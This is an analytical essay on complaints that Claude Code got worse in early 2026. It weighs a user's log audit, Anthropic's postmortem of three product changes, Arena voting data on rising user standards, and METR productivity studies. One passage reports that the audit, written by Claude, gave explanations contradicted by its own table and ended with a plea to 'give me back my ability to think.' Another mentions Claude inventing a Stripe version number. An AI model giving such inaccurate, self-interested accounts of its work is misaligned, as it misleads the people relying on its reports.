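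Cherny was probably right about the display, since the length estimated from the signatures barely changed when the text disappeared. That estimate didn't need the text, so his suspicion about Claude's mistake does not apply to it.

He also named two changes that did affect how much the model thinks. Adaptive thinking became the default with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, and medium effort became the default on 3 March. Anthropic considered medium effort the best balance of intelligence, speed and cost for most users, and Claude Code had announced the change in a dialog that let users opt out. Anyone who wanted more thinking could choose high or maximum effort, or turn adaptive thinking off. Anthropic would also test high effort as the default for business customers. VentureBeat reports that on 7 April it made high effort the default for them and several other groups.

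Cherny offered both changes as explanations for the drop of two-thirds by late February, but the effort default changed on 3 March, too late to have caused it. The new default may not explain what the team saw in March either. Laurenzo replied that her team had been using maximum effort for some time and that it had not helped, according to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026). Vanik said that he had also turned adaptive thinking off. Neither said when they had changed these settings, and people often change settings only after the trouble starts, so the defaults may still have affected part of the data. Turning adaptive thinking off also had a drawback, since Opus 4.6 cannot think between tool calls when it works to a fixed budget, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*.

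Anthropic closed the issue as completed, but in the Hacker News discussion Cherny went on to describe a possible fault. Another user had sent him five sessions, and Anthropic's records showed that every request in them had been sent at high effort. Even so, Claude had done no thinking on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number for the payment service Stripe, while the turns with deep thinking were correct. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking seemed to be giving some turns too little thinking, and he recommended turning it off for now. The user did so but soon reported similarly poor results.

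This is useful evidence because the good and bad turns came from the same user, with the same model and effort setting. The user picked those sessions because they went badly, so they can't show how common the problem was. The evidence also doesn't prove that the missing thinking caused the errors, and the user's later experience suggests it was not the only cause.

### A small and unsteady baseline

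The good period contains much less data than the table suggests. From 30 January to 12 February, Claude made 72 edits to files it had not recently read. If those were 6.2% of all edits, Claude made only about 1,200 in all. The same arithmetic gives about 15,000 edits for 8–23 March. Edits made up 7.1% of tool calls in the good period, so the period had about 16,000 tool calls, or 7% of the data. At 0.9 interrupts per 1,000 calls, the user interrupted Claude about 15 times.

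The twelve hundred edits from the good period may reflect only a handful of tasks, because one task can produce hundreds of similar edits and Vanik ran only one to three sessions at a time in February. They are therefore weaker evidence than twelve hundred independent edits, which would be plenty.

In the weekly figures, Claude's reads per edit fell by 71%, from 21.8 between 30 January and 1 February to 6.3 in the week that began on 2 February. That is slightly more than the fall from the good period to the bad one, and it came before any of the changes that Cherny named. The figure of 21.8 is probably based on fewer than a hundred edits. The work may also have moved from exploring the code to changing it, which would lower the ratio without any loss of quality.

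January would have been a better baseline, but Claude had deleted most of that month's logs. The good period is the oldest data that survived, and Vanik thought quality was already slipping in February. If he was right, the audit understates the decline. The last four days of the good period also came after the switch to Opus 4.6, while the baseline for thinking length ends on 8 February, the day before the switch. Comparing the two sets of figures therefore mixes different baselines.

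The script's count of zero before 8 March is very weak evidence of a change. Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which Claude had used it, so the list was bound to find more matches in the period that supplied the phrases. He also does not say whether he ran the finished list over messages from before the script existed. If he did not, the earlier count would be zero whatever Claude had written. Some of the phrases can also be accurate, since a bug that Claude calls an "existing bug" sometimes is one. The categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, but the stated total is 173.

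Claude wrote the audit, which is another reason for caution, mainly about the explanations. It claimed that in the good period it never misplaced code among comments "because the model always read the file first", but its own table lists 72 edits from that period to files it had not recently read. Claude was also explaining a decline that the user already believed in, and it ended with a plea to Anthropic: "Please give me back my ability to think." Anyone with the logs can rerun the counts, so they deserve more trust than the explanations.

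### The team's work changed too

In early March, encouraged by February's results, Vanik began running five to ten or more sessions at a time across ten projects, up from one to three sessions on two parts of IREE. About a quarter of the month's requests came from subagents, which are agents that another agent launches to do research or review code.

That alone could lower the number of reads per edit. If a subagent reads six files and passes on a summary, the main agent may go straight to the edit, and no reads appear in its own log. New projects also need new files, which Claude Code creates with the same tool it uses to overwrite a whole file, so some of the rise in whole-file writes may come from new files.

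In the count of edits to unread files, "unread" means only that Claude had not read the file recently. Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* reports "File not read yet" errors from another project, so Claude Code apparently rejected at least some edits to files the model had never opened. Claude had therefore probably read some of the "unread" files in Vanik's logs much earlier in the session. Editing those files is still a risk, but a smaller one. The Rhizome log, from January or earlier, contains 644 reads and 990 edits, or 0.65 reads per edit. Vanik's ratio was more than twice as high even in its worst week. The ratio depends so much on the project and the way of working that a low value means little unless the same kind of work used to produce a higher one.

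The interrupts are harder to explain away. Someone supervising ten sessions can't watch each as closely as someone supervising two, so interrupts per tool call should have fallen if quality had held steady. Instead, they tripled between the second and third periods. The doubling after 24 March is weaker evidence. Judging by the totals, the team went from about 6,000 tool calls a day to about 1,400, and Vanik writes that he had retreated to supervising single sessions. A person who watches one session closely will interrupt it more often. But Claude Code also developed a real fault in that period. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic describing a change on 26 March that made Claude forgetful in some resumed sessions.

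The estimate of wasted computing power is the weakest part of the audit. Vanik's logs show 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, for almost the same number of prompts. The analysis attributes a factor of five to ten to the larger number of sessions and most of the rest to bad work that needed redoing. But most of those 16,000 tool calls come from the first two weeks of February. That would mean around ten calls for every request made that month, before counting calls from the second half. The February figure is almost certainly incomplete, and without a complete one nobody can say how much computing power the decline wasted.

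### What holds up, and what a control group would have added

The best comparison in the data is between the weeks from 13 February to 7 March and those from 8 to 23 March, leaving out the good period. Each period contains more than 14,000 edits, and both came after the switch to Opus 4.6. From the first period to the second, the share of edits made to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 24.2% to 33.7%, reads per edit fell from 2.8 to 2.0, and interrupts rose from 1.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. Apart from the interrupts, these changes are much smaller than the ones that made the audit famous, but they don't depend on a few tasks in early February. The evidence that thinking blocks got shorter in February is also sound, and Cherny's reply gives a likely reason for it.

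So Claude's behaviour in these sessions did change, and the user had to step in more often. Comparing the logs from before and after is not enough to determine how much of this was due to the product, because several things changed within about ten days in early March. Anthropic lowered the default effort and hid the thinking, the team expanded to ten projects, and Vanik began using a script that forced Claude to keep working.

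Logs from another developer whose workload had stayed the same would have helped show whether the expansion of Vanik's team explained the drop in reads per edit. If her reads per edit had fallen in the same weeks, the expansion could not have been the whole explanation. If they had stayed level while she used the same version and settings, the expansion would have looked like the more likely cause.

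shcv, in *Claude Code EAP Report*, shows how one user's logs can help to isolate a change of model. The analysis covers 518 sessions between December 2025 and February 2026, of which 329 used Opus 4.5 and 189 used Opus 4.6. Ten of the 41 projects had sessions with both models, so it is possible to compare the two on the same codebases. The tasks may still differ, since the newer model arrived later in each project.

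Vanik could have done something similar in March by running some of his sessions with February's version and settings, on the same projects and in the same weeks as the rest. If reads per edit had fallen from 2.8 to 2.4 in those sessions and to 2.0 in the rest, about half of the fall to 2.0 would have come from the change in his work and half from the change in the product. Choosing the sessions at random would have kept him from giving the harder tasks to one version.

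Anthropic was best placed to make such a comparison because it could see which users had kept high effort after 3 March and which had accepted the new default. Cherny wrote that the company had evaluated both changes carefully, but he gave no figures. Later in April, Anthropic traced the wider complaints to three changes in Claude Code.

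## Three changes to Claude Code that Anthropic's tests missed

On 23 April 2026, three weeks after Laurenzo filed her issue, Anthropic published a postmortem that confirmed much of what users had been saying and traced their complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building other agents) and Claude Cowork (an agent for office work). Unlike in August 2025, the servers were working properly, and programs that called the models directly were unaffected. A benchmark that called the models directly, using its own harness, would therefore have correctly shown no drop.

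| Change | In force | Models affected | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Claude seemed less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn | 26 March–10 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits running out early |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16–20 April | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | Worse code |

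Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

### The lower default effort

Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at high effort. At that setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort scored slightly lower but was much faster on most tasks and avoided the very long waits. It also made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic made medium effort the default on 4 March, or 3 March by Cherny's account.

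The tests did detect a small loss from this change, but Anthropic decided that the speed was worth it. The loss may have felt larger to some users partly because many test tasks are too easy to show a difference. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one mid-tier model at low, medium and high effort on a piece of code with eight planted faults and on ten maths problems. All 18 runs got full marks. On the code, high effort took only about 50% longer than low. The test is tiny and, as Saxton says, provides no evidence about long, hard work, but it shows how a test set can hide the effect of effort.

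Suppose medium effort makes no difference on three quarters of the tasks in a test, because they are easy, but lowers the success rate on the rest from 60% to 48%. The overall score drops by three points, but a developer who gives the model only hard tasks loses a fifth of her successes.

Besides thinking, effort controls how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back with the user, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026). Lower effort could therefore make Claude read less before editing, the pattern the log audit counted in March, at least for people who had kept the default.

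Most people kept the lower default, even after Anthropic responded to the first complaints with notices at startup and a more visible effort selector. They may have been content with it, or they may never have connected the setting with the results. In the Hacker News discussion of bcherny's reply, one developer wrote that he learned of the new default only after output quality had "nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work as a result. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called the lower default the wrong tradeoff in its postmortem.

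### Reasoning that kept disappearing

The caching bug involved prompt caching. Every request contains the whole conversation, so the server saves its work on the text it has already processed. When a session is idle for long enough, the server drops the saved work to make room and has to process the entire history again on the next request. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case that Cherny described, in which a user who left a session of 900,000 tokens for an hour would use a significant part of their usage limit on the next message.

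The conversation normally includes Claude's earlier thinking, so that it can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume an old session, Anthropic decided on 26 March to remove the older thinking once, when the user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code then removed it on every later turn as well. Here is how that might go for a developer who is fixing wrong dates in an export file:

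1. Before lunch, Claude traces the problem to a shared date function. In its thinking it decides to leave that function alone, because the billing code depends on it, and to convert the dates in the export code. It starts editing.
2. She returns after 70 minutes and tells Claude to continue. Claude Code clears all but the latest block of thinking, as intended. Her messages and Claude's commands and edits stay in the history. Claude rereads the code and works out again why it should not touch the shared function.
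3. Claude goes on to think about the tests, and she sends another message. All its thinking since lunch should still be there, but Claude Code clears everything except the latest block again. The thoughts about the tests survive, and the reason for sparing the date function is gone.
4. While a test is running, she adds that empty dates need handling too. Her message starts a new turn, so Claude Code now drops even the reasoning behind the work in progress. Claude can see a half-finished conversion in the export code but not why it chose to do it there. It may well decide that the shared function is a simpler place for the fix, and break the billing.

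To the developer, Claude looks forgetful or stupid, though the model's weights have not changed. Her usage limit also runs down faster. The server can reuse saved work only while the text matches what it processed before, and Claude Code kept changing that text by deleting Claude's thinking from it. A change meant to save tokens therefore probably made users use more of them. The fault lasted until the running copy of Claude Code closed, so a restart would presumably have fixed it.

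The change passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, partly because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. A SWE-bench-type task runs from start to finish without such a pause, so it could not have triggered the bug. Two unrelated changes also made the bug harder for engineers to find. One was an experiment with message queuing that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

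The display change also makes it harder to tell how many people the bug affected, and Anthropic gives no figure. If the change also suppressed the bug in most users' command-line sessions, the harm was concentrated in a minority, much as it was with the misrouted requests of 2025. The postmortem does not identify the display change, but my guess is that it may have been the one that hid Claude's thinking in March. If so, the people who had turned the summaries back on, who were probably among the most attentive users, would have been more exposed to the bug than everyone else.

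Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the engineers already knew which changes to examine and do not say how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which according to Anthropic makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, Anthropic told Claude in the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the instruction with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

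During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations with the full system prompt and again with individual lines removed, a method called ablation. If the score rises when a line is removed, that line was probably doing harm. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

Anthropic does not say what the evaluation measured, how many tasks it had, or whether the 3% drop is in percentage points. A drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance on a few hundred tasks, and anyone who tests many lines on many evaluations will eventually find one by chance. Chance is less likely here because the drop appeared in both models. Anthropic also says that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes, so it is hard to tell how much the line contributed on its own.

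The postmortem also doesn't explain why shorter text would lead to worse code. The text between tool calls may serve as working notes. A model that writes down what it has just found can use it twenty steps later, and a 25-word limit leaves little room for such notes.

Other lines in the system prompt may have mattered too, but the postmortem gives a result for only one. In early April, before the word limits existed, Hacker News users were sharing a patch for the system prompt, which they thought pushed Claude too hard towards simple solutions. Willison later noted that the Claude Code system prompt had recently shrunk by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can reduce the quality of the latest models' work. InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief remained after 20 April. That user's workaround targeted five failings at once, so its success can't show which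 instruction was at fault, although InfoQ treats it as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis.

### Complaints that began too early

None of the three changes can explain a decline that began in mid-February. In the log audit, edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose most in the period starting 13 February, 19 days before the default effort changed. InfoQ writes that the audit's symptoms "align closely" with the three causes, but that could only be true of the symptoms from March.

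The model did change in February. On the 9th, Claude Code moved to Opus 4.6, which brought both new weights and adaptive thinking. Adaptive thinking is the more obvious possible cause, because bcherny had linked it to Claude making things up in some sessions and said he was looking into it with the model team. The postmortem published later that month does not mention adaptive thinking. Perhaps the team found nothing wrong or had not finished investigating.

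Users who turned adaptive thinking off disagreed about the result. One, unlike the user whose sessions Cherny had examined, wrote that it made "a huge amount of difference". Another read the documentation as saying that the effort setting works by steering adaptive thinking. If so, turning adaptive thinking off gives a fixed thinking budget, and the effort setting no longer matters. Vanik had turned adaptive thinking off and set effort to maximum, so his effort setting may have had no effect.

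A fair test would run Opus 4.6 many times on the same long tasks, with adaptive thinking and with a fixed thinking budget, and compare the errors. Cherny wrote that adaptive thinking "tends to work better" than fixed budgets, but did not publish a comparison. Without one, at least two other explanations for the apparent decline in February are possible. Opus 4.6 may have worked differently from its predecessor in ways that did not suit this team, or the audit's baseline may have been too small to distinguish a decline from ordinary fluctuation.

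None of the three changes was in force from 10 to 16 April. If they were the whole explanation, complaints about work done in those six days should have dropped sharply, then risen again when the word limits began. Only Anthropic could count those complaints, and its postmortem doesn't include a count.

It also leaves out a complaint InfoQ found on Reddit that Claude Code hands work to the small Haiku model more often than users expect and shows this only in detailed logs. A developer working interactively may notice a bad result and correct it, but one commenter pointed out that in an automated pipeline the damage may surface only several tasks later.

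### Remedies and slow disclosure

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, keep testing the effect of individual lines, and restrict changes meant for one model to that model. It would test any change that might reduce a model's intelligence for longer and release it gradually. The company also promised a better code reviewer. It opened an account on X to explain product decisions and reset all subscribers' usage limits.

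The measures for system prompts fit the third failure well. Having more staff use the public version would help less with the caching bug than it might seem, because the display change hid the bug in that version too. An automated test that resumes an old session and checks which reasoning remains would be a more direct way to catch it. No evaluation could have settled which default effort to use, because Anthropic already knew that medium scored lower. A gradual release might have shown sooner that users minded the lower default.

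Critics objected mainly to the delay. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa of the consultancy Digiterre pointed out that the explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. He praised its detail but thought developers needed notices during the problems, even before anyone knew the cause. Kris Kang of the toolmaker JetBrains said that without such notices, developers have to guess whether the problem is in their code, their prompt, the model or the tools.

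LeadDev's summary that Anthropic "silently degraded" Claude Code for seven weeks is unfair about the default effort, which the company had announced, but the criticism is stronger for what came later. When Axios asked about the complaints for its 16 April article, Anthropic pointed it to a 6 March post by Cherny on how to change the effort setting. By the time the article appeared, Anthropic had restored the old default and fixed the caching bug, and it was introducing the word limits that day. Cherny had also discussed the possible fault in adaptive thinking on Hacker News while the issue on Claude Code's bug list stayed closed, and several people there complained that most users would never see it.

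Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that it changed the caching to make resuming a session faster and cheaper for users. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to save money on idle sessions and used speed as an excuse. A request with fewer tokens is cheaper for both Anthropic and the user, so we can't infer from the change which saving Anthropic cared about.

### Effort defaults since April

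Anthropic returned the default effort to high for models other than Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives that model's default as "xhigh", a level above high. Later Opus models have lower defaults. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists high for Opus 5 and medium for its successor, Opus 5.5.

The names of the effort levels do not stand for a fixed amount of thinking, though a developer who remembers March could easily take the second figure for another downgrade. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 at medium matched or beat Opus 5 at high on coding and knowledge work, and at any given level Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 did. These are the company's own averages, as they were in March, so a developer with unusually hard work would do well to try both levels. The Claude app now marks each model's recommended level as the default in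 the effort menu, so users can at least see whether they have changed it.

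## Unchanged models that people judged more harshly over time

The faults and settings described so far were changes in the product. But an unchanged model will also seem to get worse if people's standards rise. Chen and colleagues tested this in their November 2026 study of pickier users, using 1,260,967 votes on frozen models.

### Blind votes on frozen models

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chat models. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers side by side from two models the site has chosen, and votes that one answer is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site, published a log of nearly 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024.

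Chen and colleagues kept only the votes in which neither model changed. They counted 33 dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 models with fixed public weights as unchanged, and excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. They used votes from May 2023 onward because the site added the "both are bad" button only at the end of April.

The "Both are bad" button records an absolute judgment that neither answer is good enough, while a vote for one answer records a relative judgment that it is better than the other. A developer who says that Claude has become worse, with only her memory to compare it with, is usually making an absolute judgment of today's answer.

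### A threshold for acceptable answers

In Chen and colleagues' simple model of a vote, the voter sees two answers of quality q_a and q_b and accepts an answer only if its quality reaches a threshold r. If the better answer falls short (max(q_a, q_b) < r), she votes "both are bad". Otherwise she picks the better one.

Suppose two models answer six prompts, and voters would give the answers these marks out of ten:

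| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Vote if the threshold is 5 | Vote if the threshold is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | A | A |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | A | A |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | B | B |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | A | Both are bad |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | A | Both are bad |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | B | Both are bad |

When the threshold rises from 5 to 7, half of the votes turn into "both are bad", although neither model has changed. Model A still wins two thirds of the votes that pick a winner, but this result depends on the numbers in the example. If A had won all three of the prompts that voters now reject, its share would have fallen from five sixths to two thirds. Chen and colleagues therefore base their prediction of a stable ranking on psychology. A person who compares two answers in front of her doesn't need to remember a standard, so a change in her standard should hardly affect her choice.

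A voter may also start to look more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers the quality she perceives. Chen and colleagues count this as pickiness too, because they cannot distinguish it from a higher threshold using votes. But rejections would also rise if the answers really were worse, for example because people had begun asking harder questions.

### More rejections, the same ranking

The site kept changing which models it showed, and according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the platform, it favoured pairs of similar strength. The raw share of rejections therefore depends partly on which models happened to meet. To remove this, Chen and colleagues fitted a line with a separate starting level for each pair:

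chance of "both are bad" = level for this pair + β × months since May 2023

Because each pair of models has its own level, the slope β depends only on how votes on the same pair changed over time. The slope was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and the average share of rejections was 17.1%. In 2024 alone, the slope was 1.91 points a month.

The rise also appears without regression analysis. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose for every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The pairs included GPT-4 against Claude 2.0, two of the best models of 2023, and pairs of small open models.

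Most pairs were on the site for a much shorter time. Weighted by votes, the median pair has only 2.1 months of data, so the long-term trend is estimated by linking many short ones. The slope is 1.10 among pairs with at least six months of data, which are mostly open models from 2023. The direction of the trend is well established, but the estimated total rise of 17.8 points over the whole period is less certain.

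The extra rejections replaced decisive votes, and ties hardly changed. Among decisive votes on models of clearly different strength, the stronger model won about two thirds. That share had no trend in 2024. The margin of error allows a change of about two points either way over the 7.4 months of data, during which rejections rose by about 14 points.

The ranking was less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when few people voted on a small set of early models, and it never fully recovered. But 92% of the votes were cast in 2024.

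### Holding the prompts, models and voters fixed

A stable ranking doesn't prove that standards rose, because the ranking would also hold if every model had become worse by a similar amount or everybody's prompts had become harder. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate in 28 ways to test such explanations, and ran separate tests on individual voters. The slope was positive every time. These are some of the results:

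| Votes compared | Change in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | +1.71 |
| Same pair, adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompt | +1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | +1.30 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots only | +1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | +2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | +1.16 |
| Same pair, between changes to the voting page | +1.03 |
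| Same voter over time | +1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair | +2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

The evidence on prompts is good but not conclusive. A language model labelled every prompt for seven kinds of difficulty by the same written criteria, so the labels mean the same thing in 2023 and 2024. But the log doesn't include the text of the prompts, and two prompts with the same labels can differ a lot. Chen and colleagues calculate that unrecorded differences between prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the trend. That figure assumes that even a perfect description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation in votes. If it could explain 10%, the factor falls to 2.7, which is more plausible. The best check would be to compare votes on identical prompts from different months. The log marks frequently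 repeated prompts, and the slope for those is 1.61, but this estimate is based on so few votes that the true slope could be zero.

A vendor can also change how it serves a fixed model. Chen and colleagues looked for such changes by examining answer length, and only 8 of the 40 frozen models they checked passed their stability test. The slope for pairs of those 8 models is about a third below the main estimate, so changes in serving may account for some of the rise in rejections. A fault like the misrouted requests of 2025 would not necessarily change answer length, but it would affect one company's models for a few weeks, while rejections on Arena rose for nearly every model over many months.

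Comparing each voter's earlier and later votes tests whether judgments became harsher only because sceptics replaced enthusiasts. The most direct comparison, of the same voter on the same pair, rests on just 1,292 voters. The log also identifies people by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office, and a regular who votes from a new address counts as a newcomer. If newcomers really were harsher from their first vote, they probably formed their standards while using other AI products.

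Chen and colleagues think these standards change slowly, as people gain experience of better models. In support of this, voters were no harsher right after seeing a strong model. Two sudden jumps fit the idea less well. Rejections rose by 5.0 points on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI's GPT-4o first appeared on the site, and by 8.7 points on 7 August, when traffic surged. Standards are unlikely to rise that much overnight, so the site was probably getting different visitors or different prompts. Even without the week of the August surge, the trend is still 1.56 points a month.

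Together, the tests make it likely that people became harder to please, though probably by somewhat less than the headline figure. They can't show whether programmers became pickier faster than other people. The log marks prompts that involve code, but Chen and colleagues use the mark only to adjust the overall estimate and report no separate result for code.

### Correcting for the drift

If rejections rise by a similar amount for all unchanged models, a company can measure the rise for other models and subtract it from the rise for its own model. Suppose rejections of its unchanged model go from 15% in January to 23% in June, while rejections of other unchanged models rise by 7 points. Then only 1 of the 8 points can be specific to the company's model.

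Chen and colleagues tried this on the 18 frozen models with the most data. For each one, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that did not include it and subtracted them from the votes on its own pairs. This correction reduced the average slope from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to three, and one model now appeared to be getting better.

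The correction would work just as well if the shared cause were harder prompts, so its success is not further evidence of rising standards. The correction would also hide a real decline that affected all the models at once. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the uncorrected figure too, because people's needs may have grown, and a model that no longer meets them is a problem even if it hasn't changed.

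Newer models also had to meet the higher standard. Based on visitors' votes, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both answers slightly more often in August 2024 (20.6% of the time) than in May 2023 (19.4%).

### From chat votes to coding agents

Most Arena votes are about a single chat reply from a model that is now more than two years old, whereas a coding agent works through dozens of steps in a project its user knows well. Arena's visitors had also chosen to compare models, which most developers don't do. Nobody asked the voters what they expected or which other models they had used. The models on the site improved so steadily that the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

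A rise of 1.71 points a month is about 0.06 points a day, which is far too slow to explain why negative reports about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, or why a developer goes from happy to furious in a few days. Rising standards would explain a slow increase in complaints about every product, including those that haven't changed. That increase would also make a real fault harder to notice.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

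Developers might reply that, unlike casual visitors, they know from daily use how well their tools work. The research organisation METR tested a similar belief in early 2025, as reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

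The developers predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks with AI actually took 19% longer, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The developers had recorded these times themselves, so their overall impression contradicted their own records.

The developers could tell a long task from a short one, and their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about the difference AI made, which they couldn't observe because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. Some of them said work with AI felt easier, which may have misled them, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether this mattered.

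METR (2026) measured a speedup instead of the earlier slowdown in a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the first trial, tasks with AI took 18% less time than tasks without, and for the 47 new ones 4% less. Both margins of error include a small slowdown, but METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers would not take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. Others ran several agents at once and could no longer tell how long a task had taken.

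These refusals are some of the best evidence that developers' expectations rose. METR attributes them mainly to greater confidence in AI, although it had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to "taking an Uber".

A METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, run between February and April 2026, also asked about expectations. The median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. If the gain stays at two times, a developer who expected 2.5 will be disappointed even though the tool is no worse. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code, and they answered in the months when complaints about it were growing. Evidently many people can believe that AI tools have improved over a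 year while others, or even the same people, complain about the past few weeks.

The 2025 trial compared AI with no AI, not two versions of a tool, and its developers overrated the AI, so it does not show that developers who complain of a regression are wrong. But even after weeks of careful work, their impression of the AI's effect was off by about 40 percentage points and had the wrong sign. A developer who is sure that her tool has become 10% worse needs better evidence than that feeling, such as a blind comparison on her own tasks.

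### Harder tasks and larger codebases

Developers have also been giving their tools harder work. More data exist on this than on expectations, but nearly all come from companies that sell the tools. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) reports that, among developers using Cursor at 500 companies, simple requests rose by 22% and complex ones by 68% between July 2025 and March 2026. When better models came out, developers first used them for more of the same work and began more complex tasks only after four to six weeks.

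That delay could convince a developer that an unchanged model has gotten worse. For the first month, she gives the new model her old tasks, and it does them better than its predecessor did. Then she starts giving it tasks she would never have tried before, and it fails more often. It looks to her as though the vendor quietly weakened the model after the reviews came out.

However, the average effect is probably small. Suppose half of all requests were complex at the start, and the tool succeeds on 90% of simple requests and 60% of complex ones. At Cursor's growth rates, the complex share rises to 58% and the overall success rate falls from 75% to about 73%, which few people would notice. But a developer who moved entirely to complex work would notice her success rate drop to 60%.

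OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long the tasks people give to Codex would take an experienced human. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Some of that increase may reflect heavier use, since a person who sends more requests is more likely to send at least one long one. More than 10% of users also ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which leaves less time to check each agent's work.

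The median pull request also more than doubled in size after the first week of January 2026, according to Cursor. Its June data suggest that longer jobs end less well. Developers merged 67% of the pull requests that came from the shortest conversations with its cloud agents, and 59% of those from conversations with 12 or more turns. A developer who moves to longer jobs may therefore reject more of the results even if the tool hasn't changed, though jobs may also run long because they are going badly.

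Some evidence doesn't fit the idea that harder work makes the tools look worse. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The estimated value of the average session, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%, and the success rate of sessions that produced code also rose. Claude judged both from transcripts, so the figures are rough. The period also includes the spring regressions that Anthropic later confirmed, so the average success rate can rise while some users have good reason to complain.

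People change how they supervise an agent as they gain practice, which makes session logs harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users interrupt it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approval more often, so they step in later, when something has already gone wrong. A slow rise in interrupts is therefore normal as a developer gains experience, but it could not explain the more than twelvefold rise in Vanik's logs within two months.

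In the same study, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Harder tasks are one possible reason, but Anthropic could not separate their effect from those of growing trust, a better product and a changing group of users. Setups have also become more complex, as Tibo noted for Codex in autumn 2025.

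Growing codebases are the least studied of these changes. Melas-Kyriazi infers that AI-written code makes projects larger from a 62% rise in requests for documentation and a 51% rise in requests for code review, but does not measure the projects themselves. Growth is a plausible cause of disappointment, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial said that AI did worse in large and complex projects. Nobody seems to have tracked whether an unchanged agent fails more often as a project grows. A developer could test this by giving the same version of an agent similar tasks in an old copy of a project and in the current one.

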